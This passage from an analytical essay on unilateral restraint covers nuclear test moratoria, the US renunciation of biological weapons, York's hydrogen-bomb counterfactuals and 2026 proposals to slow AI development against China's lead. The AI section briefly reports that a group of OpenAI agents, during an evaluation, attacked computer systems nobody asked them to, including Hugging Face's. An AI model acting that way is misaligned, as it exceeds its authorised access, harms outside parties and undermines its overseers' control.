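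The moratorium may still have helped in the longer run. The United States had responded by inviting Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, which had gone unratified since the 1970s, came into force in 1990. Some historians also think that Soviet persistence reduced Western distrust. But Soviet policy changed in many other ways during those years, so it is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed.

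The largest exchange of concessions came in 1991. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union followed, but invited it to take similar steps. On 5 October Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, who by then was leading Russia, exchanged further concessions in January 1992.

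Koch writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time. The pledges were political, with no legal force and no means of verification, as Corin explains in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The American government also hedged. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, which the United States decided to retire only in 2010.

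Much of this might have happened anyway. Both sides had largely finished modernising their forces and wanted to save money. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. American commanders had less use for short-range nuclear weapons now that precise conventional ones had done well in the Gulf War, and the navy already wanted some of them off its ships. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Still, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. Bush's public commitment probably made them easier to persuade and sped up the cuts.

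Gorbachev's reply in 1991 included another one-year halt to nuclear testing. This time, members of the United States Congress responded with a bill to stop American tests, which became law in October 1992, and the United States hasn't carried out a nuclear test explosion since. Gorbachev had made much the same offer in 1985, but since then the Cold War had ended and the American build-up had been nearly completed. Bidgood and Revill suggest that rivals are more likely to respond to restraint when they are at similar stages of modernisation. Three case studies can't establish a general rule, but the two test moratoria fit this one well. In 1963 and 1991, restraint mainly helped two governments do what both already had reasons to do. There is much less evidence that it can persuade a government that wants to keep building.

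Later cases are mixed too. India and Pakistan have kept to their separate moratoria on nuclear tests since 1998, through several crises, while continuing to expand their forces. Russia promised in 2019 not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region where the United States hadn't, but got no agreement in return and ended the moratorium in August 2025. The United States promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Many countries supported the idea, but Russia and China didn't join.

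### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its work to defence, such as immunisation. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. The US arsenal had included anthrax and tularemia bacteria, which kill, and several agents meant to make people too ill to fight. In the largest of a series of trials over the Pacific in 1964, an aircraft released a 32-mile-long cloud of bacteria that stayed infectious for more than 60 miles.

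Nixon said he was renouncing biological weapons because they were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), since trials had shown that the weapons were fairly predictable and none of the agents spread from person to person. He finds it more plausible that American planners feared that cheap biological weapons would spread to poorer countries, which could use them to offset American nuclear forces. By abandoning its own programme, the United States could suggest that the weapons weren't worth having. Nixon may also have wanted to deflect criticism of American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam without giving up chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important.

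Despite the trials, Nixon's scientific advisers found biological weapons slow, unreliable on the battlefield and difficult to store. The National Security Council judged that they had little value for retaliation. Because the United States was giving up weapons it didn't much want, the decision was a weaker signal of peaceful intentions than the size of the arsenal would suggest. But it was hard to reverse, because from 1971 the government destroyed its stocks and converted its factories to other uses. It later invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the converted sites.

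Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this at first, but it changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, more than two years after Nixon's announcement. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but it allowed defensive research and had no system of inspections. According to the historian Milton Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

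### The secret Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. It created a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which worked alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the factories were designed to stand ready for a major war, and could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start.

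By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Its scientists were using genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics or escaped standard diagnostic tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes one project that tried to combine a bacterium with a virus, so that an antibiotic that killed the bacterium would release the virus. The weapons in the Soviet stockpile still used ordinary strains.

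One explanation is that Soviet leaders didn't believe the United States had stopped. A senior Russian researcher later told Western historians that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army made the problem worse by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States had secretly kept an offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, shortly before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion.

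It isn't clear how much the deception affected Soviet decisions. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that it may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told the American Congress that in his view it hadn't affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He cited interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that Soviet intelligence never found any site where such an American programme might have been. He also noted that the available Central Committee documents contain no mention of the deception, but this is weak evidence because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Both claims could be true if the false messages led Soviet officials to make more anthrax but they would have violated the convention anyway.

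The history of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it would have continued whatever the United States did. It began in 1928, when no other country had one, and grew after the United States gave up its own. By 1971 new methods in molecular genetics offered possibilities that the earlier American programme never had. A small group of senior scientists, generals and arms industry officials wanted to pursue them, and kept the programme going through the end of the Cold War. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev's government about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. He kept denying that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew. The programme seems to have been driven much more by the interests of the organisation running it than by the government's reaction to a rival. In Richardson's terms, the Soviet reaction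 to American biological weapons was weak, so American restraint couldn't have achieved much.

However, the timing also fits the objection to Osgood's scheme. The Soviet Union expanded its programme just as its rival was destroying its own stocks and a treaty without inspections was about to make a secret monopoly possible. Soviet leaders who wanted one would have acted the same way. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they couldn't determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it planned to use them against, and the relevant archives are closed.

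### What the United States lost

The United States lost the ability to retaliate with the same kind of weapon, but it kept thousands of nuclear weapons, its chemical arsenal and its research on defences. The Soviet bombers and munitions that carried biological agents couldn't have reached the continental United States, except for Alaska. Western Europe and China were in more danger, so American allies bore much of the risk of the decision.

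Whether the United States was worse off depends on whether biological weapons would have added anything to its nuclear threat. Suppose Soviet leaders thought that a biological attack on NATO had a 20% chance of provoking nuclear retaliation, which would mean a loss of 100 for them. Their expected loss from attacking would be 20. If the United States also had biological weapons, they might expect it to retaliate with those 80% of the time, for a loss of 10, and with nuclear weapons the other 20%. Their expected loss would then rise to 28. But if having a milder option made the president less willing to use nuclear weapons, so that the chance of nuclear retaliation fell to 10% and the chance of biological retaliation rose to 90%, their expected loss would be only 19. A biological arsenal could therefore have strengthened deterrence a little or weakened it. This supports the view that the United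 States could safely abstain, much as some scientists had argued about the hydrogen bomb. A country without nuclear weapons would have had less reason to think abstaining was safe.

The American renunciation of biological weapons may also have discouraged other countries from seeking them, even though it didn't stop the Soviet Union. Ed Regis, who wrote a popular history of the American programme, called Nixon's decision naive and one of the great failures of recent politics, because the Soviet Union and others broke the convention. Tucker thinks this is too harsh, and that many more countries would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. This is a judgement about motives, since nobody can observe what those countries would have done. It is plausible, because a treaty banning the weapons would have been very unlikely while the United States was still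 making them.

### Verification and the time a cheat needs

A government can abstain on its own when it would be safe even if its rival cheated. Otherwise it needs to detect cheating, and respond, before the rival gains a useful advantage. The detection doesn't have to be perfect. During the negotiations over a test ban, American officials for a time wanted 20 inspections a year, a figure based on sampling 20% of the unexplained seismic events in Soviet territory. Suppose each secret test would register as one of these events, and an inspection would always expose it. A country would escape detection 80% of the time if it needed one test, 33% if it needed five and 11% if it needed ten. If it gains 10 from successful cheating and loses 5 when discovered, cheating has a positive expected value only when the chance of escape is above one in three, which rules out any programme of five or more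 tests.

Some American officials reasoned similarly. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system that would discourage cheating, but conservative senators insisted on an ironclad one. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States would face more risk without a test ban than with one. The Soviet Union wouldn't accept more than two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The governments could agree in 1963 because they dropped the part of the ban that needed inspectors.

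Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, because legitimate laboratories use the same equipment and organisms. A government can show visitors that it has closed one factory, as the United States did, but it can't show them that there isn't another. Christopher Park, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests looking at military doctrine and training, because an army that planned to use biological weapons on a large scale would need a doctrine for using them and trained troops. A country that shared information about both could reassure others that it had no plans for large-scale use, though not that it had no weapons at all.

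The Soviet programme also shows why inspectors need to look for idle factories. Its reserve factories could have produced thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to start. A rival that needed two years to prepare its defences would have been too late even if it had noticed the order immediately. The United States and Britain didn't jointly ask the Soviet government to end its programme until March 1990, more than eighteen years after the expansion began and after the director of one of its institutes had defected. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories to visits, but its negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

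If two rivals would need the same time to build a weapon, the one that cheats gains a lead equal to the time the other takes to notice. Suppose each would need 24 months, and one starts in secret while the other starts only when it finds out 18 months later. The cheat has the weapon in month 24 and its rival has it in month 42, a lead of 18 months. That lead may matter little if both already have enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, but it could be decisive if the new weapon could win a war in a few weeks. Better inspections shorten the lead, and so does hedged abstention. If the rival had kept enough expertise and equipment to build the weapon in 18 months, it would have it in month 36, only 12 months behind.

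If both sides keep the same hedge, however, a side that cheats can also finish in 18 months. Its rival now discovers the cheating only when the weapon is ready, so the cheating side again has an 18-month lead. Hedges on both sides therefore make early detection more important. Two governments that can't inspect each other may be safer if both dismantle their factories, but each then has to trust that the other has done so.

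## How much of a lead the abstaining side gives up

A government that holds back may later discover that its rival went ahead. How much it has lost depends on how far ahead it was, how quickly it can restart, how much the rival relied on its example, and whether being late matters militarily. As in the earlier example of secret cheating, if it restarts only when it notices the rival's programme, it finishes behind the rival by the time it needs to complete its own programme minus the time the rival still needs.

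A leader can also pause and then resume. If it has a seven-month lead and pauses for five months while its rival continues at the usual speed, two months of the lead remain. But the rival may slow down, because part of its progress may come from watching, copying or stealing from the leader. This part is called follower dependence. If it accounts for half the rival's speed and vanishes as soon as the leader pauses, the rival gains only two and a half months during the pause, and the seven-month lead would last 14 months if the pause continued. In practice, the lead would run out sooner, because a rival can keep copying the leader's existing work until it catches up.

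### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller and others wanted the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", as fast as possible. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

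They disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit itself. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb, which they feared could become a weapon of genocide. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the bomb even more strongly, calling it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb.

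Neither group's argument depended on the Soviet Union holding back. The majority argued that American work on the hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Soviets from using theirs, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi also relied on this stockpile, and thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. The committee had already explained that a test was unavoidable because nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it.

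The committee's figures help to explain why it trusted the stockpile. It expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The area therefore grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, so a 10-megaton bomb, which is 20 times as powerful as a 500-kiloton one, destroys only about seven times as much area. A country with enough large fission bombs could do comparable damage to most cities.

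The committee also recommended more work on fission weapons by studying how to produce more fissile material, adapting atomic bombs for battlefield use, and developing "boosted" bombs, in which a small amount of fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. American physicists would learn about fusion from work on boosting, so the committee was proposing to abstain from building the hydrogen bomb while doing research that would shorten any restart. President Truman rejected the advice and announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb.

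### York's alternative timelines

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975), first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had listened. He begins with the actual dates. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device called Mike in November 1952. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion but couldn't be made arbitrarily large. The first true Soviet superbomb, in which a small fission explosion ignites a much larger fusion one, was tested in November 1955 and yielded a few megatons.

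York then assumes that the United States abstained and the Soviet Union ignored its example. The Americans would have detected the Soviet test of August 1953, recognised that it was partly thermonuclear and started a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a superbomb in April 1956. York thinks it would probably have been quicker, because computers had improved and the booster research would have continued.

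| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| United States abstains, worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| United States abstains, most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst plausible case, the Soviet test of August 1953 gives about 27 months' warning, and the United States needs 25 to 32 months to respond. It finishes anywhere from two months before the Soviet Union to five months after. By abstaining, the United States gives up a three-year lead but doesn't fall far behind.

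York thinks a later Soviet date is more likely because Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that a much better design than theirs existed, and the test's fallout may have contained clues about how that design worked. Without Mike, he expects they would have needed some years longer. The United States would then have kept a lead of between nine months and a little over three years.

York also thinks that a Soviet lead of a few months would have had little military effect. Going from a prototype to a large number of weapons usually takes several years, and American production capacity was greater. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb that it tested in November 1952 as a backup to the Super. That bomb was probably more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. Abstaining might have put off the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more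 interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, could negotiate about it. York thinks the chance of this was much less than even but worth some small risk.

### Objections to York

Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, doubted that American restraint would have influenced Stalin. He wrote in his *Memoirs* that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb programme, already understood what the weapon could do. They would have seen an American decision to hold back as a trick or as a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. If he was right, the hoped-for benefit of restraint was less likely, at least while Stalin was alive, but York's worst case is unchanged because it already assumes that the Soviet Union goes ahead at full speed.

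York's most probable case also depends on how much Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test. Several of them, including Sakharov, later said that their attempts to analyse its fallout had produced nothing useful. If so, an American abstention would have deprived the Soviet Union of less information than York supposed. Soviet scientists would still not have learned from the test that a bomb of that size was possible, which may have mattered more than any chemical evidence.

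The American dates are uncertain too, because they depend on an invention. During the final calculations for a 1951 test called George, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to ignite a large fusion explosion. The test was a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the United States might not have carried it out if it had abstained. York assumes that American scientists would have had the same idea soon enough after 1953. If they had taken two years longer, the United States would have been 22 to 29 months behind in the worst case.

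York also knew in hindsight that the United States would get a warning, because the Soviet Union tested an intermediate design in 1953, a step the United States had skipped. If Soviet scientists had skipped it too, the first sign might have been a multi-megaton explosion, leaving the United States more than two years behind. Nobody in 1949 could have known which path they would take. The committee thought it far from certain that they would succeed within a decade, but they took about six years.

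The case for abstaining therefore depends much more on the atomic stockpile than on the timelines. Two years without a superbomb would have been frightening, but the Soviet Union would still have risked having its cities destroyed if it attacked. A country with no other means of retaliation could not have relied on York's argument.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI

The United States leads China in AI by months, and some of the people building the technology want to give up part of that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

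Under Amodei's "pacing", companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the speed of progress and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support.

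Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a follow-up published at the end of November, proposes principles for legislation and again rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes one of them, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Under the proposals, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for these thresholds. Anthropic itself delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

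Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week wait would use up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, even if Chinese companies didn't slow down at all. Repeating the wait for every generation of models would use up more of the lead. If a new generation would otherwise appear every six months and each was delayed by the full 60 to 90 days, a seven-month lead would last roughly two years. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep developing the next model during the wait, though without the newest one's help.

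Others in the United States want either less restraint or more. President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). But Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a position in between. They want the government to prepare now for a slowdown by specifying when automated AI research would become dangerous, but they aren't certain that a slowdown's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

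The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That description is partly accurate. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants a slowdown combined with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and measures against copying American models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would slow down only because it had made sure that China couldn't catch up.

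The two governments have started talking about AI accidents. In September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and said afterwards that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line" for AI emergencies, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* notes that China hadn't publicly endorsed the idea and that American officials kept chip controls out of the discussions. The summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

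On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported finding no public statement of who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced anything that would limit how fast its companies develop AI, so for now an American slowdown would be unilateral.

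### How far behind Chinese AI is

Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. Epoch AI, a research group, measured this lead by comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same capability level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 are mostly close to this, but they differ on whether the gap is shrinking or growing. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* was reporting that new American restrictions could widen the gap to nine months.

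Whether the United States can safely slow down also depends on how far behind China would be without American help. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The best-known form of help is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese companies can also read American research, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data much more cheaply.

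The estimate comes mainly from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank in Washington. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies shorten that lead by about six and a half months through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

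The evidence for the distillation figure is thin. IFP draws partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in Hindustan Times, describes one in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. This shows that distillation can help a weak model a great deal, but not how many months it saves a company close to the frontier. In the same article, Saif Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has also worked at IFP, so this probably isn't independent support.

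Copying may also be worth less than it seems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that learns how a rival's model works still has to train its own, which might take three months, while the rival moves on. MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the Chinese companies that IFP's argument should apply to, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little need for those experiments if they could copy everything important.

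### Slowing development or delaying release

ChinaTalk compares two policies for American companies. They could give up some of the resources they use to make progress, such as computing power or AI that automates research, or they could develop models at the usual speed but wait longer before releasing them.

Giving up computing power shortens the lead less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power. If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, then each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The table applies this to American companies that permanently give up part of their computing power. IFP's estimate fits either the assumption that copying always saves China six and a half months or the assumption that it always closes half the gap, so the table shows results for both.

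| American computing power | Lead if China can't copy | Lead if copying saves 6.5 months | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

Halving American computing power would therefore use up between a quarter and a half of the present lead. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's view that the United States would lose much of its lead, but not all of it, under such a policy. Cutting computing power to a quarter might eliminate the lead. The calculation doesn't cover limits on automated research. If Amodei is right that AI has recently become much better at speeding up its own development, giving up that speedup could shrink the lead far more than the historical relationship suggests.

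For a long slowdown, it also matters whether copying gives China a head start or a higher speed. IFP's estimate describes a head start, in which Chinese companies progress as fast as American ones but would be 13 months behind without copying. If the United States stopped completely, they would catch up within about 13 months and then overtake it. The common comparison of China to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat however slowly it goes, holds only if copying provides much of China's speed. Suppose Chinese companies working alone would progress at half the American rate, and copying lets them keep up. The United States could then slow down by a quarter and stay ahead indefinitely.

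China's average lag of seven months since 2023 fits both descriptions, because in both China follows at a roughly constant distance. The water-skier comparison is probably too optimistic for a slowdown lasting years, because China is building its own data centres and chips and has many of the world's best AI researchers. The difference matters less for a delay of a few months.

Delaying release is much safer for the lead. Suppose an American company releases a model two months after finishing it. A Chinese company can match the model by copying it within seven months of release, which puts China nine months behind. Working alone, the Chinese company would be 13 months behind. If the American company waits another six months to release, copying would take until month 15, so the Chinese company does better to work alone and catches up in month 13. The true lead has grown from nine months to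 13, but to the public it seems to have shrunk from seven months to five, because the American model is on sale for only five months before a Chinese one matches it.

As ChinaTalk acknowledges, delaying release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. The delay gives a company time to stop customers from using a model to write malware, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that the company runs on its own computers or uses to help build the next one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an evaluation, so a later release date wouldn't have stopped them. So although delaying release is the policy that best protects the American lead, it does a poor job of addressing the dangers that made Amodei want to slow down.

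### Hidden models and access to chips

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can see. One ChinaTalk writer estimates that such comparisons understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often withhold their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If so, the United States has more room to slow down than Epoch AI's figure suggests. But that is only one writer's estimate, and if a Chinese company kept its best model secret, public comparisons would overstate the American lead.

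Chips are the main reason to expect the gap to last. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires many overseas data centres to get an American licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI, and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

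At three and a quarter months per doubling, losing a quarter of its computing power would put China only a little over one month further behind. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to just under three months further behind. Some companies would fall behind by much more than this average. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents most of its computing power and prefers overseas suppliers. Without them, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of chips and are less exposed.

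The restrictions may also lose their effect. Middlemen could rent computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and existing providers can apply for permission to continue. Several Chinese developers are working with Huawei to train models on its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. An analyst in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects the restrictions to speed up the move to domestic chips. A slowdown that relies on chip controls is therefore safer in the next year or two than it might be later.

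### Whether American companies can stop the copying

Chinese companies have copied models on a large scale. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since hidden more of its models' reasoning and become better at detecting these campaigns, and says early evidence suggests that the amount of data collected has fallen by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%. A Reuters source quoted by The Business Times said the new safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu's next flagship model had fallen behind schedule.

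Chinese companies can still learn from American models when they collect fewer messages. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through foreign computers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. ChinaTalk points out that programming is hard to protect, because a customer has to see the code and many of the steps the model takes. A Chinese company can run the code to check that it works and then train on it. American companies may therefore be least able to protect programming, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

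Chinese companies might also manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that they mostly use it as a cheap way to start the later stages of training, and that the big improvements then come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. On this view, Chinese companies could replace the copied data with examples written by paid Chinese experts, though this would be slower and more expensive. IFP's six and a half months would then overestimate their permanent loss. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that the value of copying a particular model changes within months, as other models learn to do the same things.

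Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models could also mean that the United States gives up more of its lead if it later slows down. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because it would help ByteDance close the gap with the leaders but make it hard to overtake them. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for a while. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares companies that keep copying to Soviet engineers who were ordered to reproduce American computer chips exactly, and so remained behind. If American safeguards push other Chinese companies to follow ByteDance, the gap will be wider at first, but Chinese progress will depend less on the American pace.

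A government planning a short slowdown soon should therefore want to block copying, since this adds months to the lead when it needs them. For a slowdown lasting many years, it might be better off with a rival that still copies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank, worries that Chinese companies could use what they copy now to automate their own research, and would keep the gains after the copying stopped.

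### Whether a few months matter

York could treat a delay of five months as unimportant because building an arsenal took years. AI companies can run a finished model on thousands of computers at once. Self-improvement could make a small delay matter even more. Suppose automating research with AI makes progress four times as fast, and the United States, with a seven-month lead, stops just before automating. Seven months later, a Chinese company reaches the same point and carries on. If the Americans take two months to notice and restart, the Chinese company will be ahead by what would have been eight months of progress at the old speed.

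The example assumes that both sides would benefit equally from automation, but automated researchers need computing power for their experiments, and the American side would have much more of it. Some Chinese researchers also think that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons, which would limit what China could do with a better AI unless that AI could neutralise them. Still, a country that stops at such a point needs to know within weeks if its rival has gone past it, whereas the United States in York's account had more than two years.

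How much of its lead a side should give up also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, as in Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for pausing. In practice, the American debate has hardly got as far as choosing a number. Some people in Washington want a larger lead before slowing down, but none of those Qian asked for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* had a clear answer about how large it would have to be. Many also worry about Chinese advantages in electricity, talent and data, which Qian thinks would matter little during a slowdown because China lacks the chips to use them. A government that never decides how large a lead is enough can always find a reason to put off slowing down. One way to enlarge the lead in the meantime is to let AI speed up its own development.

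## When one abstainer can be replaced by others

A government that leads an arms race can estimate how much of its lead a pause would use up. A company or scientist is often in a weaker position, because competitors could take over the work and build the weapon anyway. People who accept such work often say that if they don't build it, someone else will.

### What "someone else will" assumes

Refusing to do the work achieves nothing only if others can do it, will do it just as soon, and will produce a version that causes at least as much harm. In practice, a replacement may come later, cost more or work less well.

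Suppose a company could deliver a weapon today that would do 10 units of harm a year for five years, or 50 in total. If the company refuses, there is an 80% chance that a competitor delivers the same weapon six months later. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 45, which is 36, so refusing prevents more than a quarter of the harm even though a replacement is likely. In general, the share of the harm that remains after a refusal is

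r × (1 − t/T) × q

where r is the chance of a replacement, t is the delay, T is how long the weapon would matter, and q is the harm the replacement's version does per year compared with the original. The table uses a T of five years.

| What happens after a refusal | r | t (years) | q | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Replacement two years late | 1 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
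| Replacement charges 25% more, so the buyer gets a fifth fewer | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Likely replacement, six months late | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 72% |
| More reckless replacement, six months late | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 135% |

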